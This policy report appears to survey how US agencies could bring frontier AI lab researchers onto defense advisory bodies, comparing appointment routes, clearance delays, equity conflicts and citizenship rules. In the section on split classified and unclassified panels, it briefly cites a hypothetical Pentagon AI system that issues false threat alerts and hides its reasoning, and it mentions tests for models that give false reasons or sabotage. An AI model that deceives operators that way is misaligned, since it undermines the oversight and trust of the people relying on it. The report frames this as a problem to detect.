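Administrations of both parties have removed advisory board members in large numbers. Late in Trump's first term, the Pentagon replaced dozens of them, some with political allies such as Newt Gingrich. In February 2021 the new defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, removed the members of 31 of the 42 panels he reviewed. A senior official told reporters that the rush of late appointments had prompted the decision (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). The Wall Street Journal considered the scale of Hegseth's removals unprecedented, according to Latin Times' *Hegseth Fires Pentagon Advisory Board Members*, but Austin's were also very broad.

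The best-documented mass removal of science advisers in 2026 happened outside the Pentagon. In April the administration dismissed all 22 members of the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation. Senator Maria Cantwell called this "a dangerous attack on the institutions and expertise" behind American innovation, according to The California Tech's *All 22 National Science Board Members Removed* (2026). Representative Brian Babin replied that every president expects advisers to serve in line with the government's priorities. His argument is reasonable for policy advice but less convincing for technical findings, such as whether a safety test works, because those should not change with the administration.

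Joining a board is riskier for a frontier lab researcher than for a professor. A lab employee might sell shares, pay the tax and wait nine months for a clearance, then lose the seat because a new secretary dismissed all the members before the first classified study. The employee could not undo the sale, while a professor who lost the same seat would usually still have tenure and the same income as before. JASON's members are less exposed to a single official's decision, though the Pentagon can still let the group's contract lapse.

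## Appointment routes and which obstacles each removes

US agencies can take advice from an outside expert under several laws. These routes differ in who may use them, who pays and which ethics rules apply, but none shortens the clearance process. Even the quicker kinds of federal hiring usually take three to six months, while a first Top Secret clearance takes about eight. Hiring and clearance can overlap, so a faster hiring route saves an uncleared researcher little time.

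A hiring authority is the law under which an agency appoints someone. The agency can also designate most appointees as special government employees (SGEs) if it expects them to work no more than 130 days a year. A consultant hired for 40 days of advice could be an SGE, while one hired for 200 days would be subject to the full ethics rules for federal employees.

SGE status lets lab employees keep their salary and lets the lab speed up the vesting of their shares so that they can sell them. The Institute for Law & AI says that faster vesting might count as illegal outside pay for a regular federal employee. But a criminal law permanently bars both SGEs and regular employees from representing anyone before the government on a contract, or other matter between specific parties, that they worked on. MIT's lawyers interpret this law cautiously and tell staff that they will have to stay out of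 any such matter when they return to the university.

### A seat on an advisory committee

A FACA committee such as STIB can take members from any employer, including a frontier lab, and the lab may keep paying them. The appointment can be quick once officials agree on a candidate, but setting up a new committee takes longer because of FACA's requirements.

For a researcher who owns stock in an AI lab, a committee seat is the best federal appointment, because only committee members can get the (b)(3) waiver and the exemption for outside jobs. A seat does not remove the citizenship or clearance obstacles.

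### Expert and consultant appointments

Under 5 U.S.C. 3109, most agencies can hire individual experts or consultants, including company employees and people with no employer. Those who work only when needed can stay on indefinitely. The cap on base pay in 2025 was about $163,000 a year, or roughly $630 a day. A lab engineer on $500,000 earns about three times that, so it often makes sense for the engineer to waive the government's pay and keep the lab's, which the law allows.

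Consultants may not supervise federal employees, cover for staff shortages or do work that the agency's regular employees already do. The last restriction can delay an appointment while the agency's reviewers check the job description, but it should cause little trouble for an adviser, whose job is to give a second opinion.

Agencies seem to use this authority sparingly. The Federal Trade Commission had nine unpaid experts and consultants in fiscal 2021 and two in the years just before. Its inspector general found that the commission had no documented process for finding candidates.

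An agency can use this route to hire five AI researchers separately and ask each for their own opinion. But if it asks them to meet and agree on a joint recommendation, it may have created an advisory committee subject to all of FACA's requirements. A consultant outside a committee also cannot get the (b)(3) waiver, so a researcher with $10 million in lab equity would find it harder to advise alone than as a member of STIB.

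### Schedule A hiring

Schedule A is a set of exceptions to the normal competitive process for filling federal jobs. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, writes them and can add new ones without going to Congress. Four existing exceptions could cover AI experts:

- **Critical hiring need.** An agency can hire almost anyone for 30 days and extend the job once, to 60 days in any 12 months.
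- **Scientific and technical experts.** These are temporary consulting jobs, which can continue from year to year if the person works on and off for less than half of each year.
- **University faculty.** A professor with special qualifications can work up to 130 days a year.
- **Fellowships and industry exchanges.** An agency can bring in experienced people from companies for up to four years.

The critical-need exception is the fastest route. The institute thinks an agency could use it in days or a couple of weeks, whereas the other routes usually take weeks or months. But a 60-day appointment would end long before an uncleared researcher got a Top Secret clearance, so for classified work the exception helps only with people who already have that clearance.

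Schedule A employees can do the same work as an agency's own staff, so Schedule A is a better route than a consulting appointment for someone who will run tests as well as give advice. The agency must pay them on the normal federal scale, and they generally cannot waive the pay. Those with SGE status can also receive a lab salary. Section 208 applies in full, without the special allowances for committee members.

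One Schedule A exception lets agencies hire non-citizens when no qualified citizen is available. A non-citizen hired this way could work on unclassified problems but would still need a Limited Access Authorization to see classified information.

### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets an agency borrow someone from a university, a federally funded research center or a registered nonprofit. It excludes independent researchers and for-profit companies. The institute says the exclusion of for-profit companies covers public benefit corporations, the legal form Anthropic uses. A Berkeley professor or a METR evaluator could therefore take an assignment, but an Anthropic engineer could not.

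The employee must have worked for the lending organization for at least 90 days. A researcher who moved from a lab to a university in September could therefore become eligible in December, when their knowledge of the lab would be only a few months old. Shares in the old lab would still count as a conflict of interest, because borrowed staff generally follow the ethics rules for federal employees.

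The agency and the lending organization negotiate how much of the expert's salary the agency pays, which can be all, part or none. A charity can give the lender money to cover its share. That would let a small nonprofit lend an expert when it could not otherwise afford to, though the agency should ask whether the charity's donors have invested in AI companies.

Assignments usually take three to six months to arrange, and sometimes a year. The agency has to certify each new lender, and it cannot start the certification until the lender has a specific person to send. Once one agency has certified a nonprofit, other agencies can rely on that decision, so a second assignment from the same nonprofit should be easier to arrange.

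An assignment can last two years, with one extension of up to two more, and can be arranged so that the person works only when called. The lending institution can end it at any time. One expert told the institute that academics sometimes struggle to get leave for such service even in ordinary times. In an AI emergency, a university might want its own specialists back when the government needed them.

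### Consulting through a contractor

JASON's members work for a contractor, so they don't need a federal appointment. A lab employee could join if the existing members chose them and the lab agreed. The contractor pays members a fee, which the federal salary scale does not cap. The contractor's own conflict-of-interest rules apply instead of Section 208.

An agency that already has a suitable contract can order a study quickly. If it doesn't, federal purchasing rules let it skip full competition when the need is unusually urgent. The institute also recommends signing contracts with several firms in advance and keeping experts on retainer, with no guaranteed hours, so the agency can call them when needed.

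These arrangements speed up the purchase, but the consultant still needs a clearance and almost always has to be a citizen. The route also depends on contract renewals and, for new panels, on the outcome of the Project Meridian case.

### Briefing a panel without joining it

A briefer who discusses only unclassified material does not need a clearance, US citizenship or a federal appointment. Section 208 does not apply, and the briefer's employer normally keeps paying their salary. Under these rules, a Canadian researcher at a frontier lab could brief STIB next week on how the lab tests models for deception, if the lab agreed and the talk contained no export-controlled technology.

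The drawback of lab briefings is that the lab chooses what to reveal and the briefer leaves before the panel decides anything. Cleared members also cannot explain why they are asking a question. Asking how to detect sabotage by a fine-tuned model reveals little, but asking about one company's model on a particular network could reveal a secret program.

A panel can get more from briefers by inviting them back, sending written questions and asking two labs the same question separately. A 2005 ruling on Vice President Cheney's energy task force gives this some legal support. The federal appeals court in Washington held that outsiders who took part in meetings were not members unless they had a vote or a veto. The task force otherwise consisted of officials, so the same rule is less certain to apply to a panel of outsiders.

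### Detachment 201

In June 2025 the Army tried a different route and commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar and Andrew Bosworth, the technology chiefs of Palantir and Meta; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. The Army expected each to serve about 120 hours a year, or 15 working days, much of it remotely.

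McGrew's expertise was the closest to what an advisory body lacks, since he had led research on frontier models until fall 2024. The others ran products or engineering divisions. A senior executive can also decide to spend 15 days with the Army, while most researchers would need their employer's permission.

Unlike an advisory seat, a reserve commission gives a researcher federal job protection while serving, so a lab could not lawfully fire them for reporting for duty. But they would have to join the military, and many researchers who might advise it would refuse to do that. Officers also ordinarily need a security clearance, so the usual citizenship rule and wait for clearance still apply.

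The appointments immediately raised questions about conflicts of interest. Palantir is one of the Army's main software suppliers, and Meta had just announced that it would work with Anduril on headsets for soldiers. Three days after the ceremony, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. According to The Wall Street Journal, the four appointees could not work on projects involving their employers, share information with them, or take part in anything that could financially benefit themselves or their companies.

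If the Army applies those limits strictly, an officer from a frontier lab cannot help with most questions about frontier models. If it applies them loosely, the officer may be shaping a market in which their company competes. The Army does not appear to have published an account of what the four have worked on, so outsiders cannot tell how strictly it has applied the limits.

### The US Tech Force

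The US Tech Force, which OPM launched in December 2025, recruits far more people but for a different purpose. It aims to hire about 1,000 technologists a year, mainly early in their careers, for terms of one or two years to modernize government systems and speed up the use of AI. Defense One (2025) reported that about 20 companies had joined at launch, including Meta, Palantir and xAI. LawAI later counted about 30, including OpenAI, and OPM has since added others such as Scale AI. Partner companies can nominate employees, and they supply most of the experienced managers who lead the teams.

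Members are full-time federal employees under Schedule A, paid by the agencies they work for. Someone from a partner company must take unpaid leave or resign. The program expects that they will keep their unvested stock, but each company reviews the details, and an agency's ethics office may have to review them again for each project. A senior lab researcher would therefore take a large pay cut for up to two years without being certain of keeping the stock.

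OPM wanted the first full group of 1,000 in place by September 2026. Robles (2026) reported in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* that agencies had hired about 500 engineers by mid-November. That is about half the target, but about twice as many as the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired in a year. The total does not show how many came from frontier labs.

The hiring process was probably a bigger problem than a shortage of applicants. In *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* (Kupor, 2026), OPM's director told agencies in June that 1,829 qualified technology candidates were available through Tech Force and some other programs. In *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, the Federation of American Scientists blames the process, in which agencies share a list of candidates but each interviews and decides at its own pace. Kupor had said early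 on that "we've got to crawl before we run" (Friedman, 2025, *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative*).

The Presidential Management Fellows, an older program for young federal managers, had the same difficulty. OPM chose the finalists and agencies decided whether to hire them, and over ten years about half of the finalists never got a federal job. An AI reserve that only kept a list of approved experts could fail in the same way.

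The Tech Force may help advisory bodies indirectly. In June, the Pentagon began its own recruiting drive within the program, called War Force (Graham 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Some of its recruits will presumably get clearances and later return to AI companies. An advisory body that recruited them soon afterward could avoid a new investigation, though most would be junior engineers who had spent two years away from frontier models.

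Such programs can also change abruptly. The Obama administration created the U.S. Digital Service to bring in technologists for limited terms. Nextgov's *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers* (2025) reports that President Trump turned the service into the home of DOGE, his cost-cutting group, on his first day back in office, and that many of the service's employees quit or lost their jobs.

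### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

Work on the AI National Security Strategic Reserve has begun, but no members are publicly known. NSPM-11 gave OPM until October 3, 2026, to "initiate efforts to establish" the reserve in coordination with the Department of Homeland Security. The White House set no size, budget or opening date, so OPM could have met the deadline with preliminary planning alone.

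The first public terms appeared on December 1, when OPM briefly published a draft recruitment website. A spokesperson said staff had posted it in error. The Washington Sun obtained screenshots, which Dagens' *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (2026) summarizes. Volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies, including on where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. They would probably be SGEs, so their employers could keep paying them.

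The draft requires US citizenship and a security clearance, although NSPM-11 mentions neither. If applicants must already have the clearance, the reserve could start quickly but would mostly attract people from defense contractors and research centers, because few lab researchers have ever needed one. If OPM plans to sponsor new clearances, the first lab researchers to apply might not be ready until late 2027.

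Under the draft, members would never advise on matters tied to their own employers. It is reasonable to keep an OpenAI researcher away from OpenAI's contracts, but if the rule also covered any question that affects frontier labs in general, the researcher would have little left to do. OPM is still working out the conflict rules with federal ethics officials. Section 208 applies unless the Office of Government Ethics writes an exemption for the reserve.

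Dan Meyer, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, said using unpaid experts under federal ethics rules "has been tried, and it has been difficult." Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists objects that the government needs permanent technical staff more than a "band aid" of outside advisers. The administration has pushed thousands of technology workers out of federal jobs, and part-time volunteers may struggle if nobody at an agency knows its systems well enough to tell them where to look.

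### A pre-cleared reserve corps

The Institute for Law & AI proposed a more ambitious reserve in 2025. The government would clear a pool of experts in advance, train them together and call them up as SGEs for short periods. The experts would get pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. The institute suggested that the reserve could be housed in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or the government's standards agency.

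Clearing a pool of experts in advance is the most promising way to address the clearance delay. Members would keep working at their labs during their investigations, so their knowledge would be current when an advisory body needed them. Clearing 200 people would cost at least $1 million, at a starting price of $5,000 each, which is small compared with what they earn.

Members of the corps would also have to report foreign travel and contacts for years, perhaps without ever being asked for advice. Unless they took part in regular classified exercises, they would arrive at their first study knowing little about how the military uses AI.

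Job protection would stop a lab from punishing someone who answered a call to serve, but a manager could still discourage employees from signing up. The institute expects labs to resist most during a crisis, when they want the same people themselves. A standing advisory body could avoid much of this resistance by scheduling its meetings months ahead and away from major model releases. The proposal leaves the citizenship and equity problems largely unsolved.

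### Personnel exchanges with companies

The institute also suggests that Congress extend the IPA to companies that employ AI security experts, with safeguards against undue influence. Labs could then lend staff and share the cost, as universities do now. This change would make little difference for a short advisory appointment, since an SGE can already keep a lab salary, but it would help an agency that wanted a lab engineer for six months of technical work.

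The Pentagon already has an employee exchange program with companies, under 10 U.S.C. 1599g. The company keeps paying the employee's salary and may not charge the government for it. An exchange must last at least three months, which is far more time than a board member normally gives. Company employees on exchange may not see trade secrets or other nonpublic information of commercial value to their employer.

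That last rule would be a sensible condition for any wider exchange, but it is hard to apply to AI. A lab engineer helping the Pentagon test several models would learn things about competitors' products that would be useful to their employer. Ethics rules on stock would still apply, and an engineer who stayed for more than 130 days would lose the advantages of SGE status. Exchanges work best for building test tools or training government staff, because the visitor does not need other companies' secrets for that work.

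### Universities and nonprofit evaluators

Recruiting from universities and nonprofits avoids more obstacles than any change in hiring law, because these researchers qualify for IPA assignments and many own no stock in AI labs. The institute thinks staff at small safety nonprofits may be more likely to be US citizens than staff at large companies, because small organizations are less able to sponsor visas. Nonprofit staff also tend to earn less, so they would give up less income by joining the government.

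Federal hiring filters can still exclude good candidates. Some independent AI safety researchers have only a bachelor's degree and a short résumé, and an official who cannot judge their work may prefer a candidate with a doctorate but less relevant expertise. A technical interview with someone who works in the field would be a better test than credentials.

Two or three people from these groups would be a good start for a body of 40. They would still need clearances, and current lab staff would need to brief them on how the newest models were trained.

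### A cleared core with an unclassified panel

An advisory body could also divide its work between a small cleared group, which would study the classified problem, and a larger panel, open to non-citizens, which would answer unclassified technical questions. The cleared group would write each question, a classification officer would check it, and the panel would reply in writing.

The Institute for Law & AI describes a hypothetical Pentagon system that issues false threat alerts and hides its reasoning. The unclassified panel could train an openly available model on invented data and see whether the model developed the same fault. It could also say which tests catch a model that gives false reasons for its decisions, how often those tests fail, and what evidence a supplier should provide. For most of this work, a British or Chinese researcher with recent experience would be as useful as an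 American one.

The panel could not say what had gone wrong in the real system because it would have no access to the alerts, the sensor data or the records of what the model did on the classified network. It also could not judge whether an enemy had planted false data, or whether switching the system off would be more dangerous than leaving it on. Even after a successful experiment, the panel would not know whether the imitation resembled the real system closely enough.

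Rewriting a question to remove secrets can also remove the detail that explains the fault. The uncleared members might recommend retraining the model when the actual cause was a tool that the model could use only on the secret network. At least one cleared member therefore has to know frontier AI well enough to notice when an answer doesn't fit the facts. A split panel still reduces the number of cleared AI experts a body needs, perhaps from five to one or two.

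The deemed-export rule restricts who can see some unclassified technology, so the panel would have to rely mainly on published research and public models. Answers that are harmless individually can also become classified when combined, and the panel's members might then be unable to read the final report.

The panel's legal form would determine the terms on which lab employees could serve. Running the panel through a contractor is probably the simplest option, because panel members would avoid Section 208 and could receive a fee. Lab employees could join if their employers consented. They would still have a commercial interest in general advice about testing, so the panel should publish their holdings and include people who own no lab stock.

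### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is already close to the unclassified half, though it is a government office that tests frontier models, not an advisory body. It has recruited people with the experience that American boards lack. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI.

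Jobs in the British civil service are normally open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some other Europeans. In its job advertisements, the institute has invited people of any nationality to apply, even if they do not meet these rules. New staff must pass a basic identity and criminal record check. The institute has strongly preferred people who could also pass a counter-terrorism check, and has asked for higher clearance only for particular posts.

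This route lets a researcher start useful work before, or without, clearance for secret material. Higher British clearances usually depend on how long someone has lived in the UK, and five years is normally expected for regular access to secret material. A recent immigrant can therefore test models for several years, then move to more sensitive work.

The institute has managed to hire despite paying much less than a lab. In 2025 it advertised technical salaries of roughly £65,000 to £145,000. People may accept lower pay because the jobs are full time, involve unreleased models and lead to published research. An American board that meets a few times a year to discuss missile ranges offers few of those attractions.

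The British example is good evidence that a government can recruit frontier AI experts if it asks for a clearance only when the work requires one. It is weaker evidence about military advice, because most of the institute's known work concerns commercial models. A US advisory body could copy the institute's hiring rules for an unclassified panel, but it would still need cleared citizens to apply the panel's advice to a secret system.

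### The routes compared

The table covers a researcher who works at a frontier lab, owns its stock and has no clearance. The citizenship column applies to someone who is not a US citizen. "Remains" means the route leaves the obstacle in place for classified work.

| Route | Employer | Citizenship | Clearance time | Equity | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACA committee seat | Lab staff eligible if lab agrees | Remains | Remains | Eased by a special waiver | Lab may keep paying |
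| Expert or consultant | Lab staff eligible if lab agrees | Remains | Remains | Remains; narrower waiver | Capped, or lab keeps paying |
| Schedule A | Most exceptions open to lab staff | Remains | Remains; can outlast the job | Remains | Federal scale; SGEs may add lab pay |
| IPA assignment | Excludes lab staff | Remains | Remains | Remains for those who kept shares | Shared by agreement |
| Contractor, as at JASON | Lab staff eligible if lab agrees | Remains | Remains | Contractor's rules replace Section 208 | Consulting fee |
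| Unclassified briefing | Lab decides what to share | Removed | Removed | Section 208 does not apply | Lab keeps paying |
| Detachment 201 | Job protected by law | Remains | Remains | Remains; barred from employer's projects | Lab job continues |
| US Tech Force | Must take leave or resign | Remains | Remains | Reviewed case by case | Federal salary only |
| Strategic Reserve (draft terms) | Keeps lab job | Remains | Clearance required; sponsorship unclear | Rules unfinished | Lab may keep paying |
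| Pre-cleared corps (proposed) | Job protected by law | Remains | Removed by clearing people early | Remains | Similar to military reservists |
| Company exchange | Lab staff eligible if lab agrees | Remains | Remains | Remains | Lab keeps paying |
| Unclassified panel run by a contractor | Lab staff eligible if lab agrees | Removed, apart from export rules | Removed | Contractor's rules replace Section 208 | Consulting fee |
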